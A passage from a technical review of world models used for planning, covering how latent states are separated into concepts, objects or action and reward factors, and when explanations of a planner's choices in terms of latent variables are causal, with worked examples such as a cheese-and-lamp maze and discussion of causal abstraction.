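The variables matched the true concepts almost perfectly, but the labels and rules alone didn't guarantee this. A comparison system with the same labels and rules learned only some of the concepts, and a version of the planner trained with a different form of fuzzy logic learned none. One rule was that if the agent moves right but stays in the same cell, the cell to its right is a wall. A network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognise walls, but also by never recognising the agent, because the "if" part is then never true. Andreoni and colleagues had to prevent the second outcome by stopping the rule from changing how the network recognises the agent.

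They also tested whether the labels still fitted when the game changed. In a new version, the door opened and closed at every step once the agent had pressed the button. They replaced the rules without retraining the network, and the planner still solved 94.9% of the games. If the "door" variable had encoded something else that worked only under the old rules, many of these plans would probably have failed. But the games are deterministic, a single image shows the whole state of the game, and the rules are complete. Andreoni and colleagues warn that weaker knowledge may allow reasoning shortcuts.

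### Attempts to prevent leakage

Discrete codes round each concept to true or false, so 0.90 and 0.99 become the same value. When Parisini and colleagues did this and trained the head separately on the true concept labels, neither leakage score differed significantly from zero on any data set. However, a head trained on those labels is less accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. It reached 75% on sprite images, 66% on 3D shapes and 84% on photographs of birds, compared with 100% for the full lists.

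Even a rounded variable could change with the wrong factor in unfamiliar conditions. For example, moving a sprite could make the network mistake its shape. The results from PIWM don't settle this, because the best version used discrete codes for the image and not for the physical variables. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a more direct remedy, penalising a variable during training for any information it encodes beyond its concept.

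A residual gives the model somewhere to put information that the concepts don't cover. Peper and colleagues found some benefit in a world model with 64 latent variables, only the first few of which had physical labels. Using separate encoders for the image and the physical state reduced long-range prediction errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the researchers didn't measure leakage.

The model may come to rely on the residual instead of the labelled concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such a channel as a direct route for leakage. Representing concepts as vectors can also cause leakage. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment on concept embedding models, the design from which the reinforcement learning system above takes its concept layer. On photographs of birds, accuracy stayed essentially the same after researchers removed up to 90%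 of the concepts, so most of the information behind the answers evidently didn't depend on which concepts were named.

When a concept embedding model is trained, the true value of a concept randomly replaces the predicted one. These interventions make the model respond better to later corrections, but Parisini and colleagues found that the improvement can be misleading. For each concept, the model computes one vector for "true" and another for "false" from the image, so it can put more information about the answer into whichever vector a correct intervention would select. A correction then improves the answer partly because it selects the more informative vector, whatever the concept means. This happened on two of five data sets, and the effect was stronger when training included more interventions.

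Changing the input avoids this problem. Peper and colleagues shifted the lander's position in the images and trained the model to shift its latent state to match, which reduced prediction errors at every range (the effect was smaller in Cart Pole). The same method could address the sprite example by moving the sprite during training and penalising any change in the variables for shape and size. The method requires knowing which factors to vary, and a variable could still respond to a factor nobody thought of.

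## How are learned world models made to separate their latent state?

Concept labels are often unavailable, and the conditions for component-wise recovery are hard to check, so designers of recent world models mostly aim for a weaker property, modularity. They divide the latent state by object, by how each part relates to actions and rewards, or by which variables are active at a given moment. Their experiments mostly measure how often the agent completes its task, which can improve even if no part of the state comes closer to encoding a single concept.

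Many of these agents plan with the cross-entropy method (CEM). The planner draws a few hundred random action sequences, predicts where each one leads, keeps the best few dozen, and draws new sequences that resemble them. After several rounds, the agent carries out the start of the resulting plan and then plans again. The planner often ranks sequences only by how close the predicted final latent state is to the latent state for a picture of the goal.

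### One part per object

Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, start from an existing encoder that turns each video frame into a fixed number of object slots. The encoder stays frozen, and only the predictor learns. A predictor can often do well by extrapolating each object's own motion and ignoring the other objects, so Nam and colleagues hide some objects during training. For a hidden object, the predictor gets only the slot from the first frame, $t_0$, which identifies the object. It must infer the object's later states from the other objects and the agent's actions. Training minimises

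$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t_0 < \tau \le t}\; \sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \|\hat s^{\,i}_\tau - s^i_\tau\|^2 + \sum_{\tau > t}\; \sum_{i} \|\hat s^{\,i}_\tau - s^i_\tau\|^2\Big]$$

where $s^i_\tau$ is the slot of object $i$ at time $\tau$. The first sum covers the past of the hidden objects $\mathcal{M}$, and the second covers the future of every object.

On videos of colliding objects, masking four of the seven slots raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.7% to 68.8%, while masking only one raised it to 49.7%. Masking also increased planning success from 60.67% to 88.67% in Push-T, the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026, *CausalDreamer*).

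Because the encoder was frozen, the slots were the same with and without masking. The whole improvement came from better prediction, and no latent variable became easier to interpret. If the encoder has divided the picture well, a slot stands for one object, but nothing assigns the numbers inside it to position, colour or shape. Nam and colleagues use "causal" in the model's name to mean predictive dependencies that stay stable under masking, and they don't claim that the model identifies causes.

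*Latent Particle World Models* (LPWM; Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) divides the state further, within each part. It represents a frame as a background and many "particles". Each particle has two numbers for position, two for size, one for depth (which determines what appears in front), one for transparency, and a vector of appearance features. A decoder turns the appearance features into a small image patch and pastes it at the particle's position, so the position variables have a meaning by construction, much as AXIOM's do, although a neural network estimates their values.

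It is less clear what a particle stands for. Each one starts from a patch of the image and can move only within a region around that patch, so different particles probably represent the same object as it crosses the picture. "Particle 12 moved left" would then describe a visible piece of the scene, and someone would still have to work out which object it belonged to. The appearance vector can also mix colour, shape and orientation.

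LPWM learns by reconstructing video frames and predicting the next particles. Since many videos come without a record of actions, it also infers a "latent action" for each particle, seven numbers that account for the particle's change between two frames. During training, one network infers these numbers from both frames, while a second learns to predict their distribution from the past and present alone, which lets LPWM sample possible futures. But the latent actions add more unnamed variables to the model.

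Daniel and colleagues compared LPWM with a model of the same size that uses fixed image patches instead of particles. On robot videos with written instructions, LPWM's generated videos were much closer to real ones, with a Fréchet video distance of 47.8 against 146.9 for the patch model (lower is better). On another robot data set, the two were almost equal, at 163.9 and 164.4. In a cube-pushing task, LPWM succeeded 92.7% of the time with one cube and 62.1% with three. The best competing method reached 94.8% and 89.4%, though it trained a separate policy for each number of cubes. These experiments support using particles to predict video, but they don't test whether recolouring an object would leave its position and size variables unchanged.

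### Parts defined by action and reward

Another approach divides the state by its role in the task. IFactor, the 2023 world model by Yu-Ren Liu and colleagues, divides it into four groups, and the agent chooses its actions using only the two that are relevant to the reward. If the separation works, an observer can rule out the choice of music as the reason a self-driving car braked, because the music is controllable but irrelevant to the reward. Within a group, however, the car's speed and direction could still appear as two mixtures, like $u$ and $v$.

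CausalDreamer applies the same four categories (controllable or not, reward-relevant or not) to a world model that already exists. A frozen encoder compresses each frame into 4,096 numbers, $v_t$. Four networks then re-encode all of these numbers into groups of 1,024 each, and the two networks for the controllable groups also receive the last action. With $z_t$ for the four groups together, the training loss is

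$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|Q(z_t) - v_t\|^2 + 0.1\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(h(Z_t^{AR}, Z_t^{\bar{A}R}),\, r_t\big)\big]$$

The first term trains a decoder $Q$ to recover the original numbers, so the groups together must keep the information in the frame. The second term trains a predictor $h$ to estimate the reward $r_t$ from the two reward-relevant groups, the controllable $Z_t^{AR}$ and the uncontrollable $Z_t^{\bar{A}R}$. CE is the cross-entropy between the predicted and actual reward.

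These losses don't guarantee that each group holds only the kind of information it is named for. Every network takes the whole frame as input, and the frame already shows the result of the last action, so an "uncontrollable" group could store the agent's position. The "reward-irrelevant" groups can hold information about the reward without penalty. The separation weakens further during planning, because the model that predicts future states uses the action for all four groups and estimates rewards from all four. Jha and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and did not test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions.

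They did test the reward-irrelevant groups, by changing only the background of two tasks. In the new representation, 79% of the resulting change fell in the reward-irrelevant groups for one task and 74% for the other, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the original encoding. The definition of disentanglement requires this kind of intervention, and the results show partial separation, since the remaining 21% and 26% of the change reached groups that the background should not affect.

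The planning results are weaker evidence. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, CausalDreamer averaged 0.199 over ten familiar tasks and the original model averaged 0.175. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because further training without the four groups gave 0.167, though from fewer runs. But about 70% of the gain came from a single task, in which a robot finger turns an object. Without that task, CausalDreamer would average 0.195 and the original model 0.187.

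On six altered tasks, CausalDreamer averaged 0.307, compared with 0.246 for the original model. CausalDreamer did better with a new background or object and worse in all three new mazes. Jha and colleagues report no significance tests.

### Separating the agent from other moving things

When a planner measures distance to the goal in latent space, another object's movement can change that distance even when the agent has made no progress. In *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with FactorWorld, which uses a frozen encoder's output to derive separate codes for the fixed scene, the agent, and other moving objects.

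For training, a simulator combines four trajectories of the agent with four trajectories of the other objects in each scene, which gives 16 versions of events. Let $z_{ij}$ be the agent code when the agent follows trajectory $i$ and the other objects follow trajectory $j$, and let $\bar z_i$ be its average over $j$. Two losses penalise any change that the other objects cause:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[\frac{\|z_{ij} - \bar z_i\|^2}{d}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\tau \log \sum_j e^{\rho_{ij}/\tau}\Big]$$

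Here $d$ is the length of the code, $\rho_{ij}$ is the size of the deviation (up to a cap), and a small $\tau$ makes the second loss depend mostly on the largest deviation. The code for other objects has matching losses with the roles reversed. FactorWorld is therefore trained on nearly the same quantity that EMPIDA measures.

A code that never changed would satisfy both losses, so Shi and colleagues also train the agent code to predict the agent's position and movement, and the object code to predict those of the other objects. Another loss keeps the codes from becoming constant, and a further one keeps the scene code the same in all 16 versions.

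They measure separation by dividing a code's average change when the wrong trajectory varies by its average change when the right one varies. In MiniGrid, a simple grid world, this ratio was 0.51 for the agent and 1.21 for the other object in the original representation, and it fell to 0.13 and 0.15 in the two new codes. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the ratio for the code for other vehicles fell from 30.6 to 10.7. That code still changes about eleven times as much with the agent's own trajectory as with the other vehicles' trajectories, perhaps because the camera view is centred on the agent. An explanation that treated the code as representing only the other vehicles would therefore be badly misleading.

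Even in MiniGrid, the agent code contains some information about the other object. Adding it to a probe's input reduced the error in predicting the object's state by 13.7%. Both codes also cover several concepts by design. The agent code, for example, has 64 numbers for position, orientation and movement.

### One planning step in FactorWorld

To plan in MiniGrid, FactorWorld predicts the agent's position and orientation, the goal's location and the walls, instead of using latent distance. It makes initial predictions from the full representation, then uses the agent code to adjust the agent's predicted position and orientation, and all three codes to adjust the predicted goal location and walls. Shi and colleagues trained these predictions on 98,000 labelled images.

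The planner combines the new prediction of the agent's position with its previous belief and the last action, much like the Bayesian update in active inference. It then builds a map and calculates the cheapest remaining route from each possible next position. For each action $a$ (turn left, turn right or go forward), the total cost is

$$1 + 12\,w(a) + 6\max(N(a)-1,\,0) + V(a)$$

where $w(a)$ is the estimated probability that the agent would run into a wall, $N(a)$ counts earlier visits to the resulting position and orientation, and $V(a)$ is the remaining cost from there. The planner takes the cheapest action, then repeats the whole process.

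Suppose the agent hasn't visited either position before, and the remaining cost is 5 after going forward and 7 after turning left. With a 30% chance of a wall ahead, going forward costs $1 + 3.6 + 5 = 9.6$ and turning costs 8, so the agent turns. With a 10% chance, going forward would cost 7.2, so the agent would go forward. "It turned left because it expected a wall" is therefore a causal explanation in ordinary words. But the explanation relies on the probability of a wall, which comes from a labelled prediction that the three separated codes only help to adjust.

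Shi and colleagues tested how much each code contributes to success in MiniGrid:

| Input to the labelled predictions | Success |
|---|---|
| Full representation | 78.80% |
| Full representation, scene and agent codes | 81.20% |
| Full representation and all three codes | 82.40% |
| The same, with the object code from another episode | 82.40% |
| The same, with the object code set to zero | 81.47% |
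| Three codes only | 78.93% |
| Three codes only, from a less separated version | 81.20% |

The three codes raised success by 3.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 7.76, so there may be no real improvement. The planning method mattered far more, since CEM reached only 13.56% success with the full representation. Giving the planner the object code from the wrong episode did not change average success. Individual decisions may still depend on that code, but there is no evidence that its content helps the planner reach the goal.

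An earlier experiment by Shi and colleagues shows that a planner using a separated representation can ignore distractions and still prefer actions that make little progress. They kept the agent and goal fixed, changed the other object, and checked whether a latent-distance planner still chose the same first action. It did so 40% of the time with the full representation and 90% of the time with a representation of the agent alone. In a separate test, however, the planner with the agent-only representation reached the goal in only 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 10 for the planner with the full representation.

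### What would have happened anyway

In the Decomposed World Model (*DWM*), Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) split the predicted next state $\hat z$, instead of the current one, into a "world" part and an "action" part. Their example is a block on a sloping table, which slides whether or not the agent pushes it. They add a second output to the predictor and treat it as the world part, $\hat z^w$. The action part is the remainder, $\hat z^a = \hat z - \hat z^w$.

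Zhang and colleagues use one loss that swaps in actions from other examples and trains the world part of the prediction to stay the same for the same history but differ between histories. Another loss penalises overlap in direction between the two parts. After training, changing the action gave the world part only 0.2% to 1.1% of the full prediction's variance. They conclude that the model learned the intended separation.

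The test by Zhang and colleagues shows only that the world part does not depend on the action. None of the losses compares the world part with what happens when the agent does nothing, and a code that only identified the current situation could also be the same for every action. Calling the world part "the effect of gravity" would therefore need more evidence. It also can't directly explain a decision, because they remove it before planning and use only the full prediction.

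The extra training improved planning. On three tasks with added gravity or drift, success rose from 32% to 44%, from 60% to 70.7% and from 60% to 76.7%. The baseline was LeWM, the JEPA-style model that was also compared with A-JEPA. Training LeWM on additional examples in which the agent does nothing didn't help on the first task, where success was 30%. This suggests that the improvement came from the new losses.

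It is less certain that both losses are necessary. Without the loss on overlap, success on the first task was 40% rather than 44%, a difference of two attempts out of 50.

### Sparse codes

A sparse code sets many variables to exactly zero at any moment. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *LpWM*, motivate such codes with an extreme case. (LpWM is unrelated to the particle model LPWM.) If a designer divides the environment's states into small cells and gives each cell its own on-off variable, then exactly one variable is active at a time, and the dynamics become linear:

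$$z_{t+1} = P(a_t)\, z_t$$

The matrix $P(a)$ lists where each cell leads under action $a$, like a transition table for the T-maze. Smaller cells make the prediction more accurate, but the number of variables grows quickly. With 20 divisions in each dimension, a flat room needs 400 variables and a six-dimensional state needs 64 million.

LpWM uses a looser version in which many variables can be active together. The last step of its encoder replaces negative values with zero. Training combines the error in predicting the next state with a penalty that pushes the code's distribution towards a sparse target. The penalty also prevents the encoder from giving every observation the same code. Across the predictors and code sizes that Kuang and colleagues tried, between about 30% and 65% of the variables were active on average, which is more than a hundred in a code of 384. These codes are much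 less sparse than the features of Bricken and colleagues, and nothing in the training ties each variable to one concept.

With sparse codes, a simpler model of the dynamics can be enough for planning. In Push-T, predictors of intermediate complexity succeeded 11 to 57 percentage points more often with LpWM's sparse codes than with LeWM's dense ones. The simplest predictor failed with both kinds of code, and the most complex ones did about equally well with both.

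Kuang and colleagues also examined what the set of active variables represents. They built a two-dimensional environment whose zones push the agent in different ways. The active set identified the zone with 94–99% accuracy, even when the zones looked the same, while the sizes of the active variables better indicated the agent's position. A person could therefore infer the zone from the whole set, but the result doesn't show that any individual variable represents a zone.

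When a robot arm had to move a cube, changes in the active set followed the arm's motion, with a correlation of 0.87, and had almost no relation to whether the gripper was touching the cube (0.05). Kuang and colleagues then added a loss that favours keeping the same variables active from one frame to the next. The correlation with arm motion fell to 0.40, while the correlation with contact rose to 0.61 and the correlation with cube motion reached 0.80. Planning success didn't change, so an observer can't use it to determine whether the active set mainly tracks the arm's motion or its interaction with the cube.

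### Training on interventions

Causal-JEPA hides objects from the predictor, but it doesn't change what happens to them. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, instead save the complete state of a simulator and run it twice, once with an action $a$ and once with a reference action $a_\varnothing$, which is usually to do nothing. The two runs share everything else, including random noise, so the difference between their latent states is the effect of choosing one action over the other:

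$$\Delta z = z^{a} - z^{a_\varnothing}$$

An effect loss trains the model to predict this difference. When the latent state has a slot for each object, further losses use the difference to teach the model which object the action affects first, how the effect spreads, and which objects should stay the same.

Resani and Shi's most informative test used an artificial system of four objects in a ring and three irrelevant variables, which were correlated with the action during training. The test reversed this correlation. One model had to select a single slot where the action enters, and it selected an irrelevant variable in every test case. Adding the effect loss didn't help, because the model could pass the effect on to the right object afterwards. When the model was also trained on which object responded first, it selected the correct object in 99.95% of cases, though this version also had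 a setting that sharpened the selection. The model with the lowest prediction error had no entry point for the action, so neither sparsity nor accurate prediction was enough to show where an action has its effect.

How well a model can recover the way effects spread also depends on how often it gets an observation. If A affects B and B then affects C between two observations, the data look the same as if A had affected both directly. In a larger ring, the F1 score for direct links fell from 0.999 to 0.337 as the number of steps between observations increased, while prediction error barely changed.

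Those results are for variables already matched to objects. In its main experiments, which use images, Do-JEPA builds on LeWM, whose latent state is a single undivided vector. The effect loss reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% in Push-T, relative to a model trained on the same pairs of runs without comparing them. A model can therefore learn more about what its actions cause without separating its latent state. When Resani and Shi added this kind of training to an existing planner, its success rate stayed within 3 percentage points of the original. They state that they do not recover causal variables or causal graphs from images.

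## When is an explanation in terms of latent variables causal?

Causal-JEPA and Do-JEPA use causal ideas to improve a model's predictions. The explanation that an agent went right because it believed the cheese was there is instead a claim about what the agent would have done with a different belief.

### The interventionist account

This view of explanation is called interventionism, and its best-known defender is the philosopher James Woodward. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They summarize it as the view that explaining an event means identifying what made a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A good explanation therefore gives some control over the event, at least in principle.

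A structural causal model makes such questions precise. It has one rule for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and sometimes random noise. For a simple planner, the rules might be

$$z = e(o), \qquad b = h(z), \qquad a = f(b)$$

where the observation $o$ determines the latent state $z$, the latent state determines the belief $b$, and the belief determines the action $a$. An intervention replaces one rule with a constant and leaves the others alone. Setting $b$ to "cheese on the left" cuts its connection to $z$, but $f$ still turns $b$ into an action. If the action changes, the belief made a difference.

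By this standard, causal explanations of a neural network are easy to get, because anyone with the network's weights can calculate the effect of changing any number in it. But people can't understand these low-level explanations, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. The claim about single-concept variables is therefore that an explanation can be both causal and understandable.

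What counts as an explanation also depends on what the listener knows. Halpern and Pearl (2005, *Causes and Explanations*, part II) define an explanation as a fact that the listener isn't already sure of and that, if true, would be a cause of the event in every situation the listener considers possible. For someone who knows that the agent likes cheese but not what it saw at the cue, "it believed the cheese was on the right" explains why it went right, but "it likes cheese" doesn't, because they already knew that.

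### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An explanation of a planner's behaviour can answer three different causal questions, and each requires a different experiment:

| Question | What to change | What to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Which internal variable caused the choice? | A latent variable in the running planner | The planner's choice |
| What does the model predict an action would cause? | The action given to the world model | The predicted next state |
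| What causes what in the real environment? | The environment | What happens there, including what the agent does |

A planner's predictions can be wrong about the environment and still cause its decisions. Wilson and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing objective empowerment, which is calculated from the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which is calculated from the effects the agent believes its actions have. In their T-maze, they set the agent's beliefs about these effects to the true values, so the two measures are the same. Their experiment therefore can't show how well explanations work when a model is wrong.

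Learned models can easily be wrong in this way. They learn from recordings what usually followed an action, which may differ from what the action causes.

Suppose the recordings show a person who can often see where the cheese is and goes to the correct arm 90% of the time, but they leave out what the person saw. Cheese then follows 90% of the moves in each direction. A planner trained on these recordings would predict a 90% chance of finding cheese whichever arm it chose, so it would predict little benefit from reading the cue. If it picks an arm without information about where the cheese is, it will find cheese only half the time. "It went right because it expected cheese" would correctly explain its choice, even though its model is wrong about the effect of going right.

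Good predictions, in turn, don't show what caused a choice. PIWM, for example, predicts a car's movements but doesn't choose its actions.

Changing internal variables also leaves some questions about the environment unanswered. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes a network that takes as input three handwritten digits, each in red or green ink. The network reduces each digit to a bit and computes its answer from the three bits. An auditor sees only images in which the ink is red exactly when the digit is large. The auditor can find out how a bit affects the answer by overwriting it with its value from another of these images. But the auditor would have to recolour a digit to find out whether its bit encodes colour or size, since the two always go together in these images.

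### The lamp and the cheese

Even when a variable has one clear meaning and changing it changes the choice, the obvious explanation can be false. Let $c$ be the side the cheese is on (1 for right, 0 for left), and let $w$ be a lamp that has nothing to do with the cheese (1 for on, 0 for off). A planner encodes them as

$$z_1 = c \oplus w, \qquad z_2 = w$$

where $\oplus$ means "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. To find the cheese, the planner calculates $z_1 \oplus z_2$, which always equals $c$.

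The variable $z_2$ follows the lamp and nothing else, so it meets both D1 and D2. Now suppose that the cheese is on the right and the lamp is on. Then $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 1$, and the planner works out that the cheese is on the right. Suppose it gives this conclusion a probability of 0.98, and that cheese is worth 1 and a shock −1. The expected payoff of going right is

$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-1) = 0.96$$

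and the expected payoff of going left is −0.96. An experimenter can now change the latent variable, the lamp or the cheese:

| Change | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Belief in "right" | Payoff of right | Payoff of left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.96 | Right |
| Set $z_2$ to 0, hold $z_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.96 | 0.96 | Left |
| Switch off the real lamp | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.96 | Right |
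| Move the real cheese to the left | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | −0.96 | 0.96 | Left |

Setting $z_2$, which encodes the lamp, to 0 makes the planner go left. But switching off the real lamp changes $z_1$ as well as $z_2$, and the planner still goes right. So the lamp being on did not cause the planner to go right, though an experimenter who changed only $z_2$ might conclude that it did.

The mistake is to treat a change in $z_2$ as a change in the lamp alone. The planner would have gone left if $z_2$ had been 0 and $z_1$ had stayed the same. But the resulting state, with both variables at 0, is the planner's code for "cheese on the left, lamp off". The experimenter meant to switch off the lamp in the planner's model but also moved the cheese. The new state would not look suspicious, because the planner enters it whenever the cheese really is on the left and the lamp is off.

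The result also holds if the planner sometimes takes the worse option. If it chose each arm with probability proportional to $e$ raised to that arm's expected payoff, it would go right 87% of the time. Setting $z_2$ to 0 would reduce this to 13%, while switching off the lamp would leave it at 87%.

Correlations wouldn't help the experimenter either. If the lamp is on half the time, independently of where the cheese is, then neither $z_1$ nor $z_2$ alone carries any information about the cheese's location. A probe applied to one variable at a time would miss the belief that determines the choice.

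### A clear variable that the policy bypasses

The lamp example depends on $z_1$ being a mixture. If the planner stored $c$ in $z_1$ and $w$ in $z_2$, setting $z_2$ to 0 would no longer affect the choice. But a fully disentangled latent state can still give false explanations, because the agent may not use it to choose.

Suppose planning is slow, so the designers train a second network to pick the agent's actions directly from the camera image. The planner still runs, and a screen displays its variables. The screen shows a belief of 0.98 that the cheese is on the right and a payoff of 0.96 for going right, and the agent goes right. The variable is labeled correctly, and the belief is true. But the belief didn't cause the agent to go right, because the second network doesn't take it as input. Setting the variable to "left" would change the display but not the action.

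Watching the agent wouldn't expose the problem, because the belief and the action both depend on the same image and could agree in every run. They would disagree if conditions changed. For example, if the arrow at the cue started to point away from the cheese, the planner might learn this while the second network kept following the arrow.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a minimal example of a latent variable that has a single, obvious meaning but explains nothing the model does. They imagine adding one neuron to a language model to encode whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as it did before.

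Conversely, a planner may use a variable even if changing it has no effect, because the planner may have a backup. Suppose it stores the cheese's side in two variables and goes right if at least one of them is set to "right". When both are, changing either one alone makes no difference, so someone who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters. The definition of a cause in the first part of *Causes and Explanations* handles such cases by allowing the tester to change other variables first. Once the second variable is set to "left", changing the first alters the choice, and the same holds in reverse, so both count as causes.

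### True explanations from a mixed state

A causal explanation doesn't require disentanglement. In the lamp example, neither variable encodes the cheese, but the planner still has a belief about the cheese, $b = z_1 \oplus z_2$. An experimenter who knows this formula can change that belief without changing the planner's belief about the lamp. When the cheese is on the right and the lamp is on, this means changing $z_1$ from 0 to 1, and the planner then goes left. To change only the belief about the lamp, the experimenter has to change both variables, and the planner still goes right. "It went right because it believed the cheese was on the right" therefore passes the test, while "because the lamp was on" fails it.

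The same is true of continuous mixtures. Geiger and colleagues describe a small model with two on-off inputs whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Between input and output, the model stores the inputs in coordinates rotated by 20°, so each of the two stored numbers depends on both inputs. When both inputs are 1, the stored numbers are about 1.28 and 0.60. Switching off only the first input requires lowering the first number by 0.94 and raising the second by 0.34. Undoing the rotation leaves the two inputs and a rule that checks whether they add up to 2. This simpler description and the rotated one predict the same result for every pair of matching interventions.

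For this to work, the decoding has to be correct, and it has to recover the belief that the planner goes on to use.

### What separation adds

Even if a mixed state can support true explanations, separating it is still useful, mainly because this makes interventions local and explanations short.

With separate variables, "what if the cheese had been on the left?" means setting one variable to 0, whatever the lamp is doing. With the mixed code, it means copying the current value of $z_2$ into $z_1$. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses the same XOR code to show that setting one original variable to a constant becomes an operation that depends on the other variable, and that the two original variables no longer correspond to separate parts of the code. The mixed code still gives correct answers if one translates every intervention, but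 one cannot intervene on a single concept by editing only its own part of the code.

A complete explanation gets longer as more concepts are mixed into the variable. If ten lamps were mixed into $z_1$, and each lamp also had its own variable, the planner would need all eleven variables to work out where the cheese is, and a complete explanation would have to mention eleven values instead of one. A display could show only the decoded belief, but then its readers would have to trust whoever built the decoder.

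Zaghw and colleagues also consider models in which each concept has its own block of variables. They prove that a lossless recoding of the state always preserves the match between blocks and concepts if it only rearranges information within each block or moves a block's variables to new places. Any other lossless recoding breaks the match in at least one case, though it may preserve it in others. People can therefore intervene on a whole block even if the individual numbers in it have no fixed meaning, as in an object slot.

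They tested this on small autoencoders trained on artificial data with two blocks. They translated a change to one concept into an edit of a block in one autoencoder, then transferred the edit to others that had learned their own codes. The edited outputs were almost as accurate as the autoencoders' ordinary reconstructions, with normalised errors of at most 0.012 compared with about 0.008. However, only four of the ten additional autoencoders reconstructed the data well enough to be included, and the researchers needed labelled examples to identify which block held which concept.

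### Causal abstraction

To judge whether a decoding is correct, one needs a standard for when a simple causal story fits a complicated system. Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues develop, provides one. It compares a detailed model $L$, such as a neural network, with a simple model $H$, such as "form a belief about the cheese, then go there". One function, $\tau$, translates states of $L$ into states of $H$. Another, $\omega$, translates interventions. The simple model fits if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

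$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we make the matching intervention on the simple model and run that. Marconato and colleagues apply the same idea to a person's concepts in their consistency condition for concepts that depend on one another.

In the strictest version, constructive abstraction, each variable of the simple model corresponds to its own set of variables in the network, and the sets don't overlap. A looser version lets us first recode the network's state without losing information, for example by rotating it. The cheese-and-lamp planner needs the looser version, because recovering the cheese and recovering the lamp both require $z_2$.

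The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its state with the value from a second input, and checks whether the output is what the simple model predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. In the maze, the researcher would replace the belief about the cheese in one run with the belief from another. There are 16 ordered pairs of runs, since the cheese and the lamp each have two possible values in a run. The planner makes the predicted choice in all 16 if the researcher uses the correct decoding, but in only eight, no better than guessing, if the researcher has mistaken $z_2$ for the belief about the cheese. Interchange interventions can therefore expose a wrong label if the researcher tries enough pairs.

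In a large network, nobody knows the right recoding in advance, so researchers train one. Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation of the network's state that gives the highest interchange accuracy. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe its use on a network that is given two pairs of objects and must determine whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm first computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The researchers couldn't find these intermediate results in groups of neurons, but found them after rotating a layer.

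### Maps that make every algorithm fit

Allowing recodings more complicated than a rotation creates a serious problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if any lossless recoding is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different internal states, that in every layer each possible output has some state that leads to it, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

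If every input produces a different internal state, the state identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated recoding can then use the state to look up the input, work out what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and select a state that makes the network give the same output. The match comes from the recoding, so it isn't evidence of how the network normally works. In the maze, such a recoding could make it appear that a planner first calculates whether the lamp matches the cheese, even if it doesn't.

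The experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. On the task with two pairs, a complicated recoding reached more than 80% interchange accuracy on an untrained network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". They fitted a simple algorithm for this task perfectly to untrained models of every size they tried. One model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most complicated recoding, the algorithm fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage. Accuracy with a rotation followed the model's ability more closely.

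One reply is that explanations should also work in new cases. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe the recoding in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a recoding on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low, so it is a poor guide to how the model works.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm even if matching the two takes a strange recoding, because the recoding still gives full control over the network in the cases it covers. But they argue that a claim of this kind can be true without being a good explanation. People usually want to predict what a system will do in new situations, and a recoding that doesn't reflect how the system works is unlikely to help. This seems right, though it means that passing intervention tests on familiar inputs isn't enough to show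 that an explanation is useful.

Another reply is to permit only simple recodings, such as rotations or other linear maps. *Parasite Features* shows that this helps less than one might hope. For example, the neuron for the subject's gender has no influence, but the model might also have a number that determines whether the verb is singular or plural. We can write the state as (gender, verb), where gender is 1 for feminine and −1 for masculine, and verb is 1 for plural and −1 for singular. "The man next to the counter" then gives (−1, −1), and "the woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1).

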